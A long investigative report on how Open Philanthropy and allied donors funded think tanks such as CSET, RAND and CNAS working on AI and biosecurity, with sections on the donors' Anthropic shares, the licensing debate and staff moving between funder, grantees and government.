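After Matheny left for the White House in 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million that August in general support over three years, particularly for CSET's work on security and AI. This added about $13 million a year to a launch grant worth $11 million a year. Either Open Philanthropy had come to trust the institution as well as its first director, or it trusted his successor, Dewey Murdick.

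Press reports give a different figure for this renewal. Politico (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, put it at $42 million. So did CSET, which announced that its main funder had completed "agreements" with the university to add that amount. The likely explanation is a second grant, of $3.33 million over three years, that Open Philanthropy recommended for a CSET project on biology. The two grants add up to $42.25 million. With the launch grant the total is $97.25 million, which matches the $97 million reported in Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). (The funder also refers to a grant in January 2021, which this total leaves out.)

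The two grants came from different teams. Muehlhauser investigated the $38.92 million grant, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity, investigated the $3.33 million one. The smaller grant funded a study of how much dual-use research takes place in the biosciences and how risky it is. Dual-use research is work that could help people do harm as well as good, such as an experiment showing how a virus becomes more contagious. The project was about biological research in general, and the funder did not describe it as a study of AI's effect on biology.

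Biology therefore probably entered CSET as a conventional biosecurity question, more than a year before ChatGPT. It accounted for only a little over 3% of the $97.25 million total, but CSET could also spend its general support on biology. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* that some of the new money would pay for reports on biotechnology. By 2024 another donor regarded combining AI and biology as normal. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, the record of a $275,000 grant to CSET, lists biotechnology among the fields in which CSET would study the use of AI.

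CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker told Politico that the center retains "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Murdick argued that the large grant made this easier, since researchers could follow the most important topics without producing something for a sponsor every few months. In 2021, when Baker was CSET's director of operations, she told The Hoya that the funder's trust in CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to winning a larger grant.

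These statements are compatible, because an agreement can fix a broad mission and leave the conclusions open. But CSET would have had little other funding to rely on if the funder had lost that trust. Its other named supporters gave much less. The largest sum that CSET announced from the Hewlett Foundation was $5 million over five years for work on AI and cybersecurity, about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave.

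### The gifts to RAND

RAND's connection with the funder began in 2014, when Good Ventures paid $103,000 for a report on how Vermont might legalize marijuana, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. The commission had a set subject, lead researcher and deadline, and the funder remarked that RAND's rates seemed "fairly high". In 2020 the AI programme gave RAND a grant for one researcher's work. The grants became much larger and less specific after Matheny became RAND's president in 2022.

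| Date | Amount | Recommending team | Use |
|---|---:|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | AI | Policy training programme and research fund |
| May 2023, later increased | $14 million, then $16.5 million | Biosecurity | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | AI | Training, graduate school, China centre and research fund |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | AI | Policy training programme and research fund |
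| July 2024 (probable) | $5 million | AI | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | AI | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | AI | Same four uses as October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million | AI | Testing AI systems, over three years |

Most of these entries come from the funder's own grant pages, including Open Philanthropy's pages on the first AI gift and a smaller one that followed. The October 2023 entry comes from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The dates of the $6 million and $10 million gifts come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Open Philanthropy listed the $5 million gift under AI without a date, so its month is inferred from later records that mention support in July 2024.

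The biosecurity gift grew after the award. Politico reported $10 million in 2023, Open Philanthropy was listing $14 million by May 2024, and the figure later rose to $16.5 million. The funder sometimes updates the amount on an existing record when it adds money, so these are probably successive totals for one gift, not separate gifts adding up to $40.5 million.

The AI team's gifts come to $42 million. The biosecurity gift brings the total to $56 million or $58.5 million, depending on the listing. Biosecurity funding therefore makes up at least a quarter of the money, a much larger share than at CSET.

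These sums are small for RAND as a whole, and it would easily have survived if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving. RAND reported revenue of $510.7 million for the year to September 2024 and $555.7 million for the following year in its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. The gifts fall within three of its financial years and average about $19 million a year, less than 4% of its revenue. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Johns Hopkins centre was meant to cover about two thirds of that centre's budget.

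But total revenue is a poor guide to how much the gifts matter inside RAND, because most of its income is already committed. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its US contract and grant revenue in the 2025 financial year. RAND says in its accounts that its contracts specify the work, its stages, and the due date of the final report, so a president cannot easily use that money to start something new.

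Contributions are more flexible but smaller, totaling $32.7 million in RAND's 2024 financial year. Gifts from Open Philanthropy's AI team in that period come to $21.5 million, or $24 million if the 2024 gift with no listed month also falls within it. If RAND recorded them all as contributions when it received them, they made up about two thirds to three quarters of the total. Open Philanthropy would then be RAND's main source of contributions that year, though still a minor source of its overall income.

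The next year, contributions tripled to $96.7 million, and the funder's listed gifts were only about an eighth of that. RAND also disclosed that one unnamed donor accounted for about 68% of the contributions it had yet to receive as of September 2025. That is roughly $35 million, more than twice the largest gift in the table. Either RAND has found another very large donor, or the funder has promised more than the public lists show.

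### What RAND's president may do with the money

Most of these were discretionary gifts, so Matheny can choose the projects, hire people and divide the money as he sees fit. Such gifts give the funder no right to order a particular study or approve a draft. The funder writes on its pages that Matheny "has designated" money for biosecurity or for training, describing the decision as his, although the two sides had presumably discussed it.

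Under the accounting rules, money is restricted only if the donor attached conditions to it. Money that RAND's management sets aside for a purpose remains unrestricted, so Matheny could change his mind about it unless the gift came with terms that the funder has not published. He could not take the money elsewhere, since it belongs to RAND. Any spending must also follow RAND's research rules and US law, which forbids charities like RAND to spend money on election campaigns or for anyone's private benefit.

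The $10 million gift of September 2025 was more specific. It supports Canary, a RAND project that develops ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The AI team recommended the gift, and its published description does not mention biology. But one of the capabilities testers most often look for is the ability to help with a biological weapon, so some of this AI money may well pay for biological tests.

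Some readers have mistaken the funder's programme headings for descriptions of how RAND used the gifts. Politico wrote that RAND received the April 2023 gift to research "potential risks from advanced AI". Senator Ted Cruz, writing to Matheny on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), used nearly the same words for the two AI gifts of 2023, which total $16 million. That phrase is the name of the funder's AI programme. RAND used part of the money for a graduate school and a centre for China studies, so a gift's heading reliably indicates which team recommended it but is weak evidence of what RAND did with it.

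Other donors can make gifts of this kind too, as RAND's *Annual giving* invites anyone to contribute to a President's Fund. Open Philanthropy's gift stands out for the funder's confidence in this particular president. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been impressed with Matheny's work in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House. A donor who already trusts someone's judgment has little need to give instructions. A critical Washington Examiner article about Matheny's White House years similarly noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates, even when the donors give no instructions.

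### RAND's safeguards and its work on biology

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes the main ones: RAND has reviewers check the quality of research before publication, trains staff on conflicts of interest, screens projects for them, and requires disclosure. RAND also promises to name the source of funding for its published research. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022, require research teams to report their assumptions, limitations, and sources of support.

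RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, for example, carries a standard notice that findings do not necessarily reflect the preferences of clients or donors. The notice states a policy but cannot show whether that policy works.

These safeguards are designed for individual studies. They would help if a donor tried to soften an inconvenient finding or an author had a financial interest in the result, but they do much less about the choice of subject. A reviewer can check whether a paper on AI and pathogens supports its conclusions, but will not usually ask why RAND wrote that paper instead of one on AI and housing discrimination. Disclosure is limited too, because RAND's *How We're Funded* lists only funders that commissioned projects worth at least $100,000 in total. A discretionary gift commissions no project, so readers have to check each publication to find out whether such a gift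 supported it.

RAND's publications on AI and biological weapons have reached mixed conclusions. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade the instructions that 11 models wrote for common laboratory techniques. They concluded that a model can give relevant instructions, but that the grading software's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

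Brent and McKelvey (2025) went much further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that flawed safety tests had given false reassurance, partly because the testers overestimated the importance of tacit knowledge. From conversations with three models released in 2024, they concluded that AI could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their method could show that the models gave accurate advice, but nobody carried out the work and there was no comparison group, so it could not show that a novice would succeed by following the advice or would do better than someone with a search engine.

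RAND published the 2024 result after receiving the first biosecurity gift and two of the AI gifts, and a donor who dictated conclusions would presumably not have wanted it. The disagreement is some evidence that RAND's researchers reach their own conclusions. It doesn't show whether they also choose their own topics, since all three publications are about whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. The newer models may also explain part of the change in tone.

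Many of the funder's critics worry about the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Hiday replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. RAND, which has well over a thousand employees, can do both. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was talking about Congress, where he said there was a sense that "we get one shot" at technology before lawmakers move on. If he is right, a donor can affect policy by paying for many good papers on one subject, even without influencing their content.

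Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the funder supports many AI policy groups that do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Baker pointed out that some CSET researchers emphasize the harms AI is doing now. These replies answer the charge that the money buys agreement, but they only partly answer Raji's criticism, because a funder can support a range of opinions and still pay for far more work on one danger than on others.

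### CNAS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that specializes in defence. Open Philanthropy's AI programme supported it on a small scale at first, with grants in 2017 and 2018 for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Danzig then wrote *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 CNAS report. Open Philanthropy cited the report when it explained why officials needed CSET, so it had funded Danzig's work at one think tank and then used his argument to justify creating another.

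Other early grants funded work on military AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,744 for projects by Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, another $101,187 paid for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on how to prevent military AI from causing accidental conflict.

The large grants came later. In July 2022, CNAS received $5.15 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, and Good Ventures recorded a further $8.32 million for the same purpose. CNAS told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from a broad range of sources if the purpose fits its mission.

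The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on both AI and biology, but Open Philanthropy listed the $5.1 million it gave the Centre in general support under biosecurity rather than AI. The next table compares the four institutions, leaving out the January 2021 grant to CSET, the early grants for Danzig and RAND's grants from before 2023.

| Institution | From the AI programme | From the biosecurity programme |
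|---|---:|---:|
| CSET | $93.9 million | $3.3 million |
| RAND | $42.0 million | $14.0 million to $16.5 million |
| CNAS | $13.7 million | None listed |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | None listed | $5.1 million |

CSET and RAND, like SecureBio, received money from both programmes. The biosecurity money paid for one defined project at CSET and a broad programme of research and training at RAND. In these listings, CNAS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience each received money from only one programme, though both study AI and biosecurity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received its biosecurity money as general support, so it could also spend it on AI. CNAS's grants were for AI policy, but it had studied biological weapons before receiving any of them. In 2011 it published a study, led by Danzig, of how Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make such weapons.

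## Other donors and the funders' stakes in AI companies

Organizations that warn about AI and biological weapons have donors besides Open Philanthropy. If these donors decide independently, then several people with separate fortunes and advisers have found the work worth funding, and it is harder to attribute the organizations' shared view to one grantmaker. The number of donors means much less if they follow Open Philanthropy's advice. Some of the biggest donors have also held shares in Anthropic, an AI company, and critics suspect that the rules the donors' grantees propose would protect that investment.

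### The allied donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, funded research on AI risk before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Much of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI, pandemics and other threats to civilization. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good each applicant could do with each additional amount of money. Software turns these estimates into a proposed set of grants, and Tallinn makes the final decision. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough for an applicant to get a grant, whereas an investigator at Open Philanthropy had to convince senior colleagues, so the two donors can choose different grantees even when they share a goal.

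The FTX Future Fund also had its own money, but its staff had closer ties to Open Philanthropy. It gave away part of the fortune Sam Bankman-Fried had made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked on grants at Open Philanthropy. The fund opened in February 2022 with AI and biological threats among its priorities, and it had committed about $160 million by that September. FTX went bankrupt in November, which removed the only new donor giving on a scale comparable to Open Philanthropy's. According to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the collapse hurt nonprofits that had counted on promised grants, and some had to return money they had already received.

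Longview Philanthropy, based in London, advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Open Philanthropy described Longview and the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as working independently of it, though it also offers to introduce its own donors to them.

Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, also covers the overlap between biology and AI, and supports NTI's forum on the subject. A donor that Sentinel advises gave Johns Hopkins about a third of what Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant provided in a single year. It is less clear how closely Sentinel consults Open Philanthropy than how closely Longview does.

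The AI Safety Fund gets much of its money from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Later that year they announced the fund, with over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. It pays for research on how to test AI models, including for biological risks. Open Philanthropy does not fund it, but it is a poor fit for researchers who want independence from the AI industry.

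### Why the funder wants more donors

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy made the case for more donors by contrasting policy work with direct aid (Coefficient Giving, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, 2025). A bed net protects a child equally well whoever bought it, but the people a policy report is meant to persuade may consider who paid for it. A conservative group has more standing with conservative politicians if its donors are recognizably conservative, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European money. Open Philanthropy added that Good Ventures was not a good fit for some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

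Many of its top grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source. If a group will take up to half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor allows it to accept one more from Good Ventures. The funder sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage other donors to give. For these reasons and others, it estimated that the grants it suggested to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety.

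The funder agrees with the critics that the source of a think tank's money affects how people receive its advice, but does not accept that the money affects the advice itself.

More donors would improve a grantee's standing, but they add a second opinion on its work only if they choose their grants independently. Open Philanthropy's partnerships team was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety. Its staff say these donors decline most of their recommendations, which suggests the donors are independent. Still, the recommendations they accept were vetted by the same investigators who advise Good Ventures. If four of a grantee's five donors follow one adviser, its budget is safer than it would be with a single donor, but there is hardly any more evidence that its work is good.

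The funder said it had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting some of that work in the meantime. It gave this as an example of what a separate judgment can add, and asked new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

Blind spots are likely to last in this field. Campos and Schiff's scholarly chapter on philanthropy against extreme AI risks describes a small sector that lacks feedback loops. A malaria charity can count deaths, but a donor who hopes to prevent an engineered pandemic can't tell from the absence of one whether the grant helped. That donor will probably rely more on what other donors and experts think.

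### How concentrated is the money?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls AI doom, has made the best-known attempt to total this funding. Her earlier count found that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, November 2025). She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

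In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map with a total of $2.879 billion in funding, about 71% of it (roughly $2.04 billion) from Coefficient Giving. That would leave roughly $0.84 billion from all other donors.

The total combines grants already paid, transfers between organizations and projections of future spending. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $8 million of it to a think tank, adding both payments gives $18 million, though the donor gave only $10 million. Projected spending may never be paid, as happened with the Future Fund's grantees.

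Two comparisons suggest the total overstates the money already spent. It is almost three times the count from 11 months earlier, yet Coefficient Giving directed only a little over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. The $2.04 billion total is also about half of the roughly $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had given away by late 2025, and global health had received far more of that than AI. Large grants in 2026 might explain some of the difference, but projections and a wider definition of the field probably explain more.

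The finding that one funder dominates is much more robust than the estimated total. To bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half, we would have to remove about $1.2 billion of its funding, or 59%, while leaving every other funder's amount unchanged. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy.

The funder also estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023, when they spent $9 billion to $15 billion, as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Weiss-Blatt's earlier total of over $1 billion for all years may therefore have been too low, or the two may have counted different kinds of work.

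None of these figures is a reliable estimate of biology's share. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund had listed a little over $260 million in grants by April 2026. Even if the map included all of them, they would be about 9% of its total. The grant labels are inexact in both directions, because some of the biosecurity money went to masks and air filters, while RAND and CSET could spend AI grants on biology. For work on the worst biological disasters, the commissioned estimate of over 80% is more relevant, though crude.

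### The OpenAI grant and the Anthropic shares

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021 and later took a job at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Mike Levine, the funder's spokesman, said the grant was for safety work and "not an equity investment", so Open Philanthropy did not stand to gain as OpenAI grew. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.

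Moskovitz did buy shares in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. In 2021 he joined a $124 million funding round that Tallinn led, and FTX later invested $500 million. Three of the four donors on Weiss-Blatt's list had therefore backed Anthropic within about a year of its founding, counting FTX's investment as Bankman-Fried's. FTX's stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

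Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he had no financial interest in the company. In the same article, Moskovitz promised that any returns from his investment "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

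In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they could not profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduced at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The shares were worth billions of dollars when Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Levine would not name the nonprofit.

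In a sweeping attack on social media, Bass (2026) said that Good Ventures held the Anthropic stake. He said the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and had become most of the foundation's portfolio. Nobody has confirmed this, but the claim about the portfolio can be checked for plausibility. Good Ventures had total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filings, *Good Ventures Foundation*. If those assets have kept their value and the foundation then received the Anthropic shares, the shares would now be about 49% of the total. "Most" would be a slight exaggeration, but the foundation's wealth would depend heavily on one AI company.

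Good Ventures' tax filing for the year to June 2025 could show whether it owns the shares, since a private foundation has to report its investments. A $500 million gift would not stand out in the foundation's total contributions, which were $801 million in the year to June 2024 and $1.91 billion the year before. If another kind of nonprofit owns the shares, its filings may include less detail about them.

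The donors' $7.7 billion stake matters much more to them than to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, which would make the stake less than 1% of it. Shareholders of that size cannot direct the company, but they have a good reason to hope it succeeds.

Coefficient Giving now plans to donate any future shares from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, as soon as it receives them. The aim is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise does not appear to cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought in 2021, which are the ones critics complain about.

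### Donors who work at the company

Anthropic's staff may soon matter more as donors than its early investors. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer calculated that this would come to $37.8 billion at the company's $380 billion valuation at the time. At a $1 trillion valuation, it would be nearly $100 billion if the founders' share of the company stayed the same.

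Anthropic has also become a donor. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and mentioned large gifts to nonprofits as one possible use. At the November valuation, those shares are worth $50 billion. Anthropic ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving, though it had separately given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

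Jeff Kaufman, who directs work on detecting pathogens at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, wrote in December 2025 that if Anthropic's staff were about to give large sums to the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good if he made them first. He was deciding when to give his own money, and there is nothing improper in that. But it shows that people who own no shares in Anthropic can still have a stake in the company's success if they work in a field that expects donations from its employees.

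Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Alexander Berger had predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Chen (2026), writing from inside the field in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also worried about dependence on AI wealth. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both heavily invested in AI, so a crash could cut several donors' budgets at once, even if those donors appear to choose grants independently.

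Conflict-of-interest rules cover only the most direct payments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and that in practice it is even stricter. Bass objects to a less direct link, in which a foundation grows rich on Anthropic shares and supports the organizations around METR. A ban on company money would not prevent this. But if every such link disqualified an evaluator, few people with pensions invested in the stock market could assess a large company.

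### Would licensing protect the donors' companies?

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Jason Matheny of RAND recommended licensing to Congress, and Paul Scharre of CNAS also argued for it. Open Philanthropy funded both think tanks.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, objected that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench the current leaders, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Three years later, *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly argued that AI firms were using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

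Levine gave nearly the opposite account in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He wrote that rules aimed at the most powerful models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and that start-ups building less dangerous systems would gain an advantage because the rules would not apply to them.

They may both be right, but about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year and is required only above a certain level of computing power. A leading company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of its revenue. A start-up with small models would pay nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger with revenue of $100 million that wanted to build a model as powerful as the leaders' would pay 20%. The rule would therefore protect the leaders from the companies most likely to overtake them. How much a licensing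 rule protects them depends on where the threshold is and whether the cost rises with a company's size.

The biological argument changes who would gain from regulation. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would put the cost on companies that make DNA and would do little for Anthropic. Limits on openly published AI models would help Anthropic much more, because it keeps its models on its own computers and competes with companies that give theirs away. One of the main reasons people give for restricting open models is that users can alter them so that they no longer refuse questions about pathogens. Such limits could therefore both reduce the danger and increase Anthropic's profits.

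Some facts count against the idea that the donors were motivated by profit. Open Philanthropy made advanced AI a priority about five years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which Open Philanthropy held no shares, supported it. People with money in AI also disagree about how regulation would affect them. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put over $100 million into a campaign group opposed to regulation. When Anthropic listed its shares, Moskovitz said that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", a change that could easily reduce the value of the stake he had given away. However, a slowdown that applied to everyone would also keep the current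 leaders in front.

Evidence could show whether licensing helps incumbents. Where such a rule takes effect, economists could count how many new companies reach the threshold and compare that with places that have no rule. Since November 2026 they can also look at share prices. If Anthropic's shares rose against those of other technology companies whenever a licensing bill made unexpected progress, investors would evidently think the rule was good for Anthropic. A single rise would be weak evidence, because other news affects the price on the same day, but a pattern over many votes would be strong evidence.

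A rule can enrich a donor who supported it for other reasons, so motive is better tested with measures on which safety and Anthropic's interests conflict, such as a compulsory pause in training or strict liability for harm. If grantees support these as readily as they support licensing, the donors' shares are probably not influencing them. Funding refusals are also relevant evidence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving turns down most applicants, so one refusal is weak evidence. A list of the AI policy groups it rejected, with its reasons and their positions on Anthropic, would be much stronger, but funders rarely publish such lists.

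## Staff and fellows who moved between funder, grantee and government

Jaime Yassif ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants until 2018, when she took a job at a grantee, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Others have moved between grantees, the White House and AI companies. Since 2022, a fellowship that Open Philanthropy started has placed AI and biosecurity specialists in government offices. Such moves could explain how organizations came to share an account of AI and bioweapons without any donor asking them to. They could also be normal career moves in a field with few employers.

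| Person | When | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Yassif | Until 2018 | Open Philanthropy, biosecurity grants |
| | Late 2018 to end of 2025 | NTI, as senior fellow and later vice president for biosecurity |
| Jason Matheny | Before 2019 | Head of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency |
| | From 2019 | Founding director of CSET |
| | From 2021 | White House, technology and national security |
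| | From 2022 | President of RAND |
| | From September 2023 | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Jeff Alstott | Before April 2023 | White House, alongside Matheny |
| | By April 2023 | RAND |
| Remco Zwetsloot | 2018 | OpenAI |
| | 2019 to 2022 | CSET |
| | From 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service |

### From grantmaker to grantee

Yassif had worked for NTI earlier. According to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she had also been an adviser at the Pentagon, where she worked on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which resulted from Senators Nunn and Lugar's bill. At Open Philanthropy she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants. The first two awards to Johns Hopkins and the first to NTI total $24.7 million, which is over 60% of the $40 million if it includes all three.

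NTI says her grants "rebuilt the field". It says the results include an index of countries' health security, a pandemic exercise called Clade X, and a new discussion about global catastrophic biological risks. NTI is not a neutral judge, since it received some of the money and later employed her. But its claim about the new discussion fits the change of subject at Johns Hopkins in 2017.

In 2017 Yassif commented on NTI's plans on the funder's behalf, and about a year later NTI announced her arrival together with the $1.9 million grant that paid for her projects. The announcement doesn't name the person who evaluated the grant. Even if Yassif wasn't involved in the decision, her colleagues were assessing a proposal she would help carry out. They needed fewer assurances about someone they knew, and NTI gained an employee who understood how a major donor thought.

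This move helps explain one resemblance between NTI's language and the funder's. In a 2023 article, Yassif, Korol and Kane wrote about threats to civilization's "long-term survival", which sounded like Alexander Berger's 2014 definition. One of the three had led the funder's biosecurity programme, and another, Shayna Korol, had come to NTI in 2022 as one of the funder's first fellows. NTI could have acquired the language by hiring people who already used it, without pressure from a donor.

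Yassif seems to have arrived at NTI with a general worry about engineered pathogens and taken up AI there. The explanations of the largest grants from her time at Open Philanthropy do not mention AI, while NTI now lists her with a report calling for urgent action against the misuse of AI in biology. She stepped down as vice president at the end of 2025 and then advised NTI as a consultant.

### Matheny and his colleagues

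Within about four years, Matheny led CSET, oversaw technology and national security policy at the White House, and took over RAND. Open Philanthropy gave large sums to both think tanks while he led them. CSET advised the government, and RAND advised his former colleagues there. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

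Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a month earlier, as one of five members. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and its members own no shares in the company. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the appointment had been through a conflict-of-interest review and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee".

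This addresses financial interests but not duties to the company. In October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board while leading Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, and the funder's AI team gave RAND another $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Both men had duties to Anthropic, which would have needed a licence under the policy Matheny was recommending to Congress.

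Matheny left the trust that December, but similar criticism continued. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objected that four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board and that one of them runs a national security think tank.

Jeff Alstott worked with Matheny at the White House and again at RAND. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first large AI gift to RAND, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's creator. He wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said the reason for this request was that the plan was unfinished. Alstott also wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, so a private draft could reach Congress without RAND's usual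 review.

In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor at CSET, testified beside him. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND and CSET shared a large donor and Matheny had led both, though they were separate organizations and a senator might reasonably have counted them as independent.

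Remco Zwetsloot spent a few months as a contractor for OpenAI, then joined the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped recruit staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who understood the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and said there were few programmes he could send them to. He knew Open Philanthropy through its support for CSET, and it agreed to fund a fellowship on a trial basis.

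### How the Horizon fellowship works

Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship in 2021, and Zwetsloot ran it as a consultant because he did not yet have a nonprofit. His nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, later took over the programme. Matheny once sat on its advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner.

Horizon first gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. The fellows then talk to government offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree to a placement, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. The host decides what the fellow works on.

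Zwetsloot says Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, but the organizers can still influence where fellows end up. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's description of the 2023 plan, the organizers offered to help applicants identify suitable hosts, coach them for interviews and introduce them to hiring managers.

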